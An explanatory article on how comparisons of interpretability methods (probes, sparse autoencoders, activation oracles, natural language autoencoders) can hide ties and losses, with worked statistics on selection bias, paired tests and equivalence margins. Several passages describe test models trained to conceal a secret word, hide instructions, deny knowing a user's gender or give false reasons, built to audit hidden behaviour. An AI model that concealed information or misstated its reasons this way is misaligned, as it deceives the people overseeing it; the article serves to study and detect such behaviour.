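# Reporting ties, losses and uncertainty when interpretability methods are compared

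## The methods compared and the steps from scores to a claim

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of building tools that turn a model's internal numbers into something a person can use, such as a yes or no, a few words, or a paragraph of description. A paper that introduces a new tool usually compares it with older ones on a few tasks and reports that the new one does better. Getting from the raw scores to that conclusion involves several choices, and each can hide a tie, a loss, or a lack of evidence.

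### Activations and the methods that use them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and then changes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers, and each activation has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then uses those scores to predict the next token.

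The logit lens, introduced by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), performs that final multiplication early. It multiplies the activation from a middle layer by the same matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. At the words "model with 175", for example, "million" scores highly in GPT-2's middle layers. The method needs no training, but it produces only a ranking of single tokens, which someone still has to interpret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave the top tokens to a second language model, which had to use them to guess a secret that the first model was concealing.

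A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, an idea that goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* give a sense of the range: whether a headline ran on a front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task the researcher runs the model on labelled examples, saves the activation at the last token of each, and typically fits a logistic regression:

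P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b to the labels, then scores the probe on held-out examples. Some probes cover a whole passage instead of one token. The simplest such probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages w·x over all the tokens.

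Probes take very little compute to run, but each one covers a single property, so a new question means new labels and new training. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

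x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each entry d is a fixed list of numbers that the SAE learned in training, f is the strength of that entry in this activation, and c is a constant. Researchers call the entries features. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so that a few features account for each activation. The dictionaries in Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments had from about 16,000 to a million features. Researchers hope that single features correspond to concepts a person would recognise. To label a feature, they look at the texts on which it is strongest, or have a language model do so. One feature in that study got the label "mentions of living rooms".

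Kantamneni and colleagues built SAE probes because an SAE alone does not answer yes-or-no questions. They computed each feature's average activation separately over the positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most, and fitted a logistic regression to only those features. They expected a small set of meaningful inputs to help where labels are scarce or unreliable, but found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

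Activation verbalizers replace the classifier with a second language model that takes activations as input and produces text about them. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), this second model, the oracle, replies in ordinary text to whatever question the researcher writes. For example, to ask whether a film review is positive, the researcher runs the target model, the one under study, on the review and saves three activations from layer 18. The oracle's prompt names the layer, contains three placeholder tokens, and ends with the question. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software rescales each saved activation to the overall size of the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, then adds the two.

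The oracles learned this from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target model's standing instructions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. One oracle can therefore replace many probes. Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the project, points out that an oracle may report a conclusion that the target model never reached. For example, the target model may encode various clues that a user is Irish without ever combining them into that conclusion, and the oracle could combine them itself.

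A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbalizer that learns without questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a small squared distance between the original and the copy. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy, their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. Because an NLA produces a description rather than an answer to a question, a grader, usually another language model, has to judge whether the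 description contains the right answer.

### The text-only baseline and text inversion

The remaining method is a text-only baseline, also called a black-box method, which uses only the target model's inputs and outputs, not its activations. In the simplest form, a researcher gives a language model the same text and question. Other forms work on the target model's output. For example, one technique Cywiński and colleagues used to elicit a model's secret was to begin its reply with "My secret is" and let the model continue.

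Such a baseline matters because activations are harder to obtain and handle than text, so they are worth using only where they yield something the text does not. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged when a researcher can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Many test questions can be answered without such information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all five tasks they used to track their NLAs' progress, so they use those scores only to compare NLAs with each other.

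Text inversion means answering a question by recovering the nearby text from an activation. The blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, by researchers in the MATS training programme, gives an example. A model solving a problem is about to abandon its approach, and the text just before that point mentions "modular arithmetic". An oracle receives the activations and answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The activations may have contained a sign of uncertainty, or the oracle may have only recovered two words that a text-only baseline could have read directly. The correct answer is the same in both cases, so the score cannot distinguish them. It is reasonable to suspect text inversion because about 600,000 of the oracle's training examples consist of predicting nearby words.

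The paper on the same experiments, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes a second way an oracle can be right for the wrong reason. An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from its own knowledge, whatever the activations contain. This kind of problem is not limited to verbalizers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to cases in which probes and SAEs produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

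### Scores and their uncertainty

An item is one test question, a task is a set of items with one score, and a suite is the set of tasks in a comparison. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a method gets right. Probes output a probability, which needs a cut-off to become a yes or no, so researchers often score them by AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

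The items in a task are a sample of all the items that researchers could have written, and a fresh sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how far a score typically strays, from sample to sample, from the value that an unlimited supply of items would give. For an accuracy p on n independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

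SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. A method that gets 70% of 200 items right has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points and an interval of roughly 64% to 76%.

The "95%" describes the procedure. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly, with all the assumptions met, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). This does not imply that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in a particular interval. The distinction is easy to miss. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including people with substantial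 training in statistics.

### Six tasks and five places to go wrong

Suppose a team tests a new interpretability method on six tasks of 200 items each. On every task, the team also runs older methods and a text-only baseline, and records the best of their scores.

| Task | New method (accuracy, %) | Best baseline (accuracy, %) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| B | 71 | 69 | +2 |
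| C | 65 | 64 | +1 |
| D | 58 | 59 | −1 |
| E | 74 | 78 | −4 |
| F | 66 | 72 | −6 |
| Mean | 69 | 67 | +2 |

On average the new method is better than the baseline, but it does better on half the tasks and worse on the other half. A reader who learns from an abstract only that it is better on average has little reason to suspect the losses. None of these statements distinguishes task A, where the new method got 40 more items right than the baseline, from task C, where it got two more.

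Between running the experiments and publishing a sentence about them, the team can mislead its readers, or itself, at five steps.

1. Choosing the tasks and settings. The table has six rows, but it does not record how many tasks the team tried, or how many layers and prompts. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, warn that when a paper reports only a few datasets, the selection may lean heavily towards the best results. Convenience plays a part too. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters*, found that 12.3% took their items exclusively from datasets that happened to be within easy reach.

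2. Giving a verdict on each task. Somebody has to decide whether 71 against 69 is a win. Miller describes the usual habit as "highest number is best": the larger figure goes in bold, often without any test of whether the gap exceeds chance. Wording can blur the verdict as well. When Karvonen and colleagues write that their oracles "match or exceed" the best baseline on three of four tasks, the phrase covers wins and ties alike.

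3. Combining the tasks. The mean favours the new method by two points, while a count of wins and losses comes out even. Neither is a mistake in arithmetic, and the team is free to lead with whichever it prefers.

4. Attaching an interval, or leaving it out. Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a team that does report an interval has to decide what it is about. Uncertainty over how the method would do on new items from these six tasks differs from uncertainty over how it would do on a seventh task, and "our method is better" sounds like a claim about the seventh.

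5. Deciding what to publish. The usual formulas assume, as Greenland and colleagues stress, that nobody used the results to choose which analyses to present. A team that publishes when task A goes well and shelves the project when it does not has broken that assumption, however careful its statistics. How often this happens in interpretability is hard to judge from the literature. In early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, which might look like a sign of unpublished failures; but they had found few convincing successes either.

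## Choosing the tasks, baselines and settings

A team can produce a win by choosing which tasks to report, before it runs any statistical tests. In the six-task table, the new method leads by 2 points on average. If the team prints only tasks A, B and C, the mean lead becomes (20 + 2 + 1) / 3 ≈ 7.7 points, and every number in the shorter table is still correct. The team can do this without being dishonest. It might drop D because its labels looked noisy, E because another paper had covered it, and F to save space, but it might never have looked for those reasons if the new method had scored better on those tasks.

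The new method leads in 11 of the 20 possible sets of three tasks chosen from the six, including all ten that contain task A. Leaving out only task A turns the 2-point lead into a 1.6-point deficit, so which method comes out ahead depends mostly on whether the paper includes that task.

Selecting the tasks with the best results for one method would create a lead even between two equally good methods. If each method's accuracy is near 70% on 200 items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The difference between them has a standard error of about 4.6 points (3.2 × √2) if their errors are independent. Over six such tasks, the three differences most favorable to one method would average about 0.7 standard errors above zero, or 3.2 points, by chance alone.

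### Reporting the best of k settings

A method that reads activations needs a layer, a token position and usually a prompt or a number of features. Suppose a team tries k settings that are all equally good and reports the highest score. Each score is the true accuracy μ plus some luck, and the best one averages

E[best score] = μ + c(k) · SE

where c(k) is the expected largest value among k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column below assumes an accuracy of 70% on 200 items.

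| Settings tried (k) | c(k) | Expected inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.3 |

Suppose an activation oracle has a true accuracy of 70% at each of ten layers, and a baseline with only one setting has the same true accuracy. If the team scores the oracle at every layer and reports the best score, that score averages about 75%, while the baseline's averages 70%. Ten of the eleven scores belong to the oracle, and all eleven have the same true accuracy, so the oracle has the highest score about ten times in eleven.

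The real inflation is usually smaller, because all ten layers are tested on the same 200 items and their chance errors tend to go in the same direction. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r); at r = 0.75 it halves, to 2.5 points. It also shrinks when one setting is much better than the others, since chance then rarely affects which one scores highest.

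Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias. Suppose the team has 400 items. It scores all ten layers on 200 of them (the validation set), picks the best, and scores only that layer on the other 200 (the test set). The layer came first partly because the validation items happened to suit it, but that luck doesn't carry over to a separate draw of items, so its expected test score is 70%. If one layer really is better, the team will tend to pick it, and the test score will show the improvement. The drawback is that half the labelled items are used for choosing. The test score also stays unbiased only if the team doesn't use it to choose. If the team sees a disappointing test score and goes back to try an eleventh layer, it is using the test set as a validation set. This mistake is easy to make, and it occurred in one of the SAE studies discussed later.

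In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a method tuned on one kind of task had a smaller measured lead on others. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given its price and colour. An agent sees ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, and must predict the rest. An AI coding agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve the predicting agent, scoring 78 variants only on car-buying models. The final variant beat the best existing tool by 2.0 points on those models, by 1.4 points on other kinds of decision, and by 0.8 points on models trained to give misleading reasons. The intervals are too wide to show how much of the decline occurred because the chosen variant had scored well on the car-buying models partly by chance, but a reader who saw only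 the first figure would expect a larger lead than was measured on the other models.

### Baselines and tuning effort

Choosing settings on validation data doesn't correct for a baseline that nobody tried to improve. A team may work for months on its own method and for an afternoon on the older one, which it runs once with the default settings. The extra work often brings real gains, so the gap remains on fresh items, but part of it comes from the unequal effort. If the team also selects settings on the test set, luck widens the gap further. With ten settings for the new method and two for the baseline, luck adds up to (1.54 − 0.56) × 3.2 ≈ 3.1 points.

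The choice of baseline can matter more than its tuning. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to give the true reason after each decision, some to give a false one, and some to give none. They compared two text-only agents with relevance patching, which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. One agent saw only the ten decisions. The other also saw what the model wrote when the researchers began its reply with the decision and the word "because".

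| Test models | Relevance patching (%) | Text only: decisions (%) | Text only: decisions and reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give true reasons | 79.4 | 73.0 | 81.8 |
| Give no reasons | 79.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Give false reasons | 78.7 | 75.0 | 73.1 |

On the models that give true reasons, the tool is 6.4 points ahead of the weaker text-only agent but 2.4 points behind the agent that simply asks why. A team that ran only the weaker agent would therefore report a win. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, meaning that an apparent gain from looking inside a model may only make up for not having asked it properly.

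To keep the effort even, one comparison gave every agent the same ten examples, language models and prompts, so that only the tool's output differed. Exactly equal effort is hard to define when one method has a layer to choose and the other has a prompt. A workable substitute is to report how many settings were tried for each method, and to give any extra tries to the side that ends up losing. A win is more convincing when the baseline had more settings tried, as is a failure to win after extra work on the new method.

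### The family of tasks

The choice of task type is the hardest form of selection to notice. A team can report every task it ran and tune everything fairly, but still have a suite that favours one type of method.

Researchers rarely know what is hidden in a real model, so they build test models with a known secret or quirk, called model organisms, and check whether a tool can find it. They usually do this by narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on data about little besides the quirk. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, sport or money, six had been trained to conceal a word in a game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

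For each model, the researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the fine-tuned version and the original. They subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned version's and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. These averages contained information about the quirk even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the researchers decoded tokens including "Culinary" from the averaged difference. When they added the difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests, the model wrote about cakes.

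They then gave these results to an agent, a language model asked to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models after five exchanges with them, and for 82% with no exchanges. The best text-only agent, which had 50 exchanges, identified it for 39%. Under stricter grading that required specific details, the figures were 30%, 24% and 1%. The text-only agents had the larger budget, so a lack of exchanges does not explain their lower scores.

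The likely cause is overfitting. The fine-tuning texts all share a topic, so the model can predict them better by representing that topic all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the activations, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A suite of narrowly fine-tuned models therefore gives activation readers a signal that may be missing from the models people want to inspect.

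They suggested mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. When the two were mixed equally, no agent averaged above the grade for identifying the broad topic. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found mixing less dependable in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated text clearly lowered an activation oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice, and made little difference four times. Other choices mattered more. When a model learned its quirk from another model's answers instead, the oracle's average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. Shuffling the order of the training data changed little, so noise in training is unlikely to explain differences this large.

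Artificial test models can also put a tool at a disadvantage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. The released versions had lost some general ability, scoring 85.7% of the original model's level on a test of conversation. The logit lens tended to improve most at helping an agent recover the hidden rule where retraining restored the most ability, though this is only a correlation. Artificial test models can hurt the text-only baseline too. One of the released models, trained to reply only yes or no, gave no reason when the researchers asked for one.

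Other families of task favour methods that read text. If the task is to determine whether editing the prompt would change the model's behaviour, the prompt and reply already contain much of the evidence, and anyone with access to the model could find the answer by making the edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built such an evaluation and found that three activation tools added nothing to reading the transcript, even after extra tuning. The *Pando* results show that the task family can change which method does better even when the tool stays the same. Relevance patching goes from 2.4 points behind the agent that reads the model's reasons to 5.6 points ahead of it when those reasons change from true to false.

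### When a restricted suite is fair

A team can legitimately use a restricted suite if the restriction follows from its question and was chosen without regard to the scores. Someone who builds a tool for auditing models that lie about their reasons has good grounds to test it only on such models, but the claim should then state that restriction. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) notes that researchers study particular models and want to draw conclusions about models in general, but the field has no agreed account of what makes a sample of models representative.

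The claim should name the population that the tasks could plausibly represent. "Our method finds hidden behaviours better than text-only methods" is too broad for a test on narrowly fine-tuned models. The evidence would support this sentence: "On 33 models fine-tuned to have a single quirk, an agent given activation differences identified the quirk more often than an agent limited to conversation; we did not test quirks that arose in ordinary training." The claim should also say that the method had access to the original model, because Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results with that model as a reference, and a real audit may not have one.

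The same goes for the six-task table. If A, B and C are the tasks in which the target model conceals something, and the team said from the start that it was studying concealment, then 7.7 points is a fair summary of those three. The team should still say that nearly all of it comes from task A. If the team thought of the restriction only after seeing the results on D, E and F, it should also report those results, with their mean deficit of 3.7 points.

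### Missing controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. This is the best-of-k problem with a very large k. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in BERT, an early Google language model. The paper replaces BERT's learned weights with random ones, runs 300 film reviews through it, and checks many directions in the activations at every layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several directions reach the conventional threshold for significance.

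Correcting for multiple tests removes that kind of false discovery, but it does not rule out mundane explanations for larger, steadier effects. In another experiment, the authors trained probes to detect sentiment in 1,000 reviews, using the real BERT and 100 randomised copies. The probes on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies. Random layers scramble the words of a review but preserve much of the information in them, and a probe can learn to detect sentiment from that information. A researcher who compares probes only with guessing therefore credits the model's own processing with information that was already in the input, and a text-only baseline guards against much the same error. The result does not show that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment.

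The control does not abolish every finding. For parts of speech, the middle layers still beat the randomised copies, and for the locations of places, a small model's last layers did. It is also cheap. With B randomised copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

so 20 copies are enough to reach 1/21 ≈ 0.048. Cheaper controls, such as shuffling the labels, need no new networks.

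Undisclosed settings can give an analyst a great deal of freedom. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of settings for finding a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, in the smallest GPT-2 on one well-studied task. Every setting came from a published implementation. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a result, two chosen at random led to different summary statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Differences in circuit size explain part of this, but when size was held fixed and left out of the statement, pairs still disagreed 27% of the time about where in the network the behaviour lies. The study covers only one model and one task, and the circuits were more consistent than random ones of equal size. Even so, an analyst who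 preferred either answer could have chosen defensible settings that produced it.

Readers can rarely tell whether that has happened. Wang and colleagues checked eleven earlier papers that built or used model organisms. All reported how often the model showed its quirk, but none fully reported whether it could still hold an ordinary conversation. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) audits five papers and warns that its method cannot detect controls that researchers ran but did not write up. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly concludes that someone who sees only the published explanations of automated decisions cannot reliably tell whether they are typical or flattering. Most remedies therefore have to come from the people who run the experiments.

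### Remedies and their costs

The strongest protection is to fix the tasks, baselines and settings before seeing any scores. *Rigor in AI* (2025) describes this practice, called pre-registration, as writing down a study's plan and expected findings before carrying it out. Mahale registered the thresholds for each conclusion, drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, and kept a dated log of whether each change came before or after the result it affected. The appendix to *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. Its authors never reclassified an unscorable prediction as passed or failed.

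A team that fixes its plan in advance is stuck with any mistakes in it. Mahale registered seven circuit-finding methods, but one crashed in all 220 of its runs, so the paper reports the failure and compares the other six. A team at an early stage may also not yet know which tasks make sense, and *Rigor in AI* asks for pre-registration only when researchers are testing a hypothesis, not while they are looking for one. The sensible compromise is to explore on some tasks and register others for the comparison. Even then, the registration date cannot prove that nobody had already tried the registered tasks, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that a team can openly declare a task that happens to suit its favourite explanation.

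A team that uses the whole of another group's suite has much less choice over its tasks. Dropping task F alone would raise the mean lead in the six-task table from 2 points to 3.6. But a borrowed suite may fit the team's question badly. If its makers used narrow fine-tuning throughout, every team that borrows it will be testing on models with the readable traces that such training leaves. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says that earlier papers' use of a measure is not enough to justify it, and asks researchers to defend their choice of benchmark as well. For suites of model organisms, Szablewski and colleagues recommend several training recipes for each quirk, matched for how often the quirk appears. That means more models to train and test, although teaching a quirk through another model's answers adds hard cases with fairly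 little effort.

The easiest remedy is a one-page appendix listing every task the team tried, with its score or the reason they abandoned it, and the number of settings they tried for each method. A reader who learns that the reported layer was the best of ten on the test set can at least discount the score by up to 1.54 standard errors. But nobody outside the team can check that the list is complete, and it leaves out studies that were never published.

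## Calling a single task a win, a loss or a tie

On task F of the six-task table, the new method got 66% of the items right and the best baseline got 72%. Whether that gap counts as a loss depends on the interval around it. Four verdicts are possible:

- **Win:** the 95% interval lies wholly above zero.
- **Loss:** the 95% interval lies wholly below zero.
- **Tie:** the interval lies wholly inside the equivalence margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. The team fixes this margin before it sees the results.
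- **Unresolved:** anything else.

When a task has very many items, the interval can exclude zero and still fit inside the margin, for example +0.5 to +1.5 points when the margin is 3 points. The difference is then real but negligible, so "tie" is the more useful verdict.

Papers often report unresolved results as ties. "No significant difference" means only that the interval contains zero, and smaller experiments tend to give wider intervals. A method that is worse than a strong baseline is therefore more likely to be reported as matching it when fewer items are tested. If the team had tested 20 items per task instead of 200, task A's 20-point lead would have had an interval from about −8 to +48, which is also "no significant difference".

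### Unpaired and paired differences

The simplest standard error for the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂, each measured on n items, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For task F this gives 4.6 points, so the 95% interval is −6 ± 9.0. The formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items. In fact both methods answered the same 200, and an unusually hard batch would have lowered both scores. A paired analysis removes that shared luck by comparing the methods item by item. Each item contributes +1 if only the new method is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. If the methods disagree on a share d of the items and their accuracies differ by δ, then

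SE = √((d − δ²)/n)

Suppose the methods disagree on 15% of the items in tasks B to F and on 30% in task A.

| Task | Difference (points) | Unpaired 95% interval | Paired 95% interval | Paired verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +11.2 to +28.8 | +12.9 to +27.1 | Win |
| B | +2 | −7.0 to +11.0 | −3.4 to +7.4 | Unresolved |
| C | +1 | −8.4 to +10.4 | −4.4 to +6.4 | Unresolved |
| D | −1 | −10.7 to +8.7 | −6.4 to +4.4 | Unresolved |
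| E | −4 | −12.4 to +4.4 | −9.3 to +1.3 | Unresolved |
| F | −6 | −15.0 to +3.0 | −11.3 to −0.7 | Loss |

The unpaired analysis gives one win and five unresolved results. On the same data, the paired analysis changes task F from unresolved to a loss, at −6 ± 5.3 points. A team that skips the paired analysis therefore leaves this loss unreported, intentionally or not.

The gain from pairing is also large on real benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models near 50% accuracy, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 points in a paired test. Averaging several answers per problem in the paired test can lower this to 2 to 4 points. Averaging helps with activation verbalizers, which may answer the same question differently each time, but not with probes, which always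 give the same output for the same activation.

The verdict on task F depends on the assumed 15% disagreement. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. At 70% accuracy, this implies disagreement on about 21% of items. The interval for task F would then be roughly −6 ± 6.3, which includes zero, so the result would be unresolved again. Readers cannot work out the disagreement from two averages, so Miller asks researchers to report the paired standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

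McNemar's test reaches a similar verdict by counting. It ignores every item on which the methods agree. Let b be the number of items that only the new method gets right, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. If the methods are equally good, each of these items is a coin toss, and

(b − c)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. On task F, b = 9 and c = 21, so the statistic is 144/30 = 4.8 and the p-value is 0.028. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives 0.043, which is safer when b + c is this small. On task A, b = 50 and c = 10, and the statistic is 26.7.

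All of these formulas assume independent items. If a test set contains ten questions about each of 20 passages, the 200 answers carry less information than answers to 200 unrelated questions would. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding up the errors within each passage before combining passages. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

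### Six tests at once

When two methods are equally good, a test at the 5% level gives a false win or loss one time in twenty. Over six independent tasks, the chance of at least one false win or loss is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%. Holm's correction keeps this chance at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

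Task A has a p-value of about 0.0000002 and passes. Task F has the next smallest p-value, 0.028, which is above the threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the procedure stops. After the correction, the table has one win and five unresolved results, the same counts as the unpaired analysis.

Correcting for six tests protects the new method from an unlucky draw on task F, but a team could misuse the correction. It could write that the new method had "no significant losses", although the best estimate still puts the method six points behind on task F. It is better to report that task F is a loss when tested on its own and unresolved after correcting for six tasks. The correction is unnecessary for a task that the team chose in advance as its main question.

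Part of the six-point deficit could also be best-of-k luck, because the baseline column holds the best of several older scores.

### Showing a tie

To show a tie, the team has to rule out differences that would matter in either direction, usually with a pair of one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 points, one test checks whether the true difference is above −3, and the other checks whether it is below +3. If both succeed at the 5% level, the result is a tie. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% at each end, matching the two tests.

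No task in the table passes the test for a tie. For task C, the paired standard error is 2.7 points and the 90% interval runs from −3.5 to +5.5. No task could have passed, because the 90% interval is about 9 points wide and must fit within a margin that spans only 6. Even identical scores would have been unresolved. If the two methods disagree on 15% of items, it takes about 450 items for identical scores to count as a tie.

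For an 80% chance of showing a tie when the methods really are equal, the team needs

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² · d / m² = 8.56 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 1,430 items

where m is the margin. An unpaired comparison would need about 4,000. This is not an unusual burden, because detecting a real 3-point difference with the same 80% chance takes about 1,300 paired items. But many test sets are too small for either. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, cites work from 2020 showing that many standard language-processing test sets could not reliably detect the gains that papers claimed on them.

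The team's choice of margin can change the results. With a margin of 9 points, tasks B, C, D and E would all count as ties, even though the baseline got eight more items right on task E. The team therefore has to choose and justify the margin before seeing the results, perhaps on the grounds that a difference under 3 points would not change which method an auditor picks. Some recent work on language models sets the margin in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes its paired design and equivalence tests from an earlier instrument that set its bounds beforehand.

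A claim to "match or exceed" a baseline needs less evidence than a claim of a tie. It has to rule out only a meaningful deficit, so one of the two one-sided tests is enough. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Tasks A and B pass it at a 3-point margin, but Task C, where the new method is one point ahead, does not.

### "Match or exceed" on three of four tasks

The "match or exceed" claim quoted earlier comes from Karvonen and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In another version of the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the oracles "are the best method on 3 out of 4". The results below are enough to check both claims.

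Three of the tasks come from Cywiński and colleagues, who trained models to conceal three kinds of information. A Taboo model gives hints about a word without ever writing it. A side-constraint model follows an instruction but refuses to reveal it. The instruction is written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A gender model answers as though the user is a woman, or a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. In the fourth task, an agent has to work out what fine-tuning has changed in a model.

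| Task | Oracle | Best other activation method | Best text-only method | Verdict against the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21% | 4% | 7% | Probable win |
| User's gender | 97.0% or 99.5% | 87% | 98% | Unresolved, near the ceiling |
| Side constraint | 59% | 52% | 97% | Loss |
| Fine-tuning change | about 2 of 5 | about 2 of 5 | slightly lower | Unresolved, perhaps at a ceiling |

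Karvonen and colleagues ran the oracles themselves but copied the baseline scores for the three secrets from the earlier paper, so they had no item-by-item comparison to report. Readers cannot compute a paired interval from the averages. The earlier team has released its models and code, so anyone could rerun the baselines.

The oracle's lead is largest on Taboo, but the scores being compared come from different sets of models. The oracle was tested on 20 models with different secret words, while the copied scores are averages over three, whose words are gold, moon and flag. If those three were unusually hard, the reported lead is larger than it should be.

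The text-only figure may also understate what text-only methods can do. In an appendix, Cywiński and colleagues asked the model for its word in another language and began its answer for it, and success rose sharply. They suspect that training had suppressed only the English word. If so, the improvement is a quirk of their models, but an auditor could still exploit it.

The ranking of the older methods on this task has changed once. In the first version of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues reported that methods using activations were more effective in one of the three settings. They later found that narrow training had made the Taboo secret unrealistically easy to read, and retrained those models with ten times as much unrelated chat. In the revised results, the best text-only method leads 7% to 4%.

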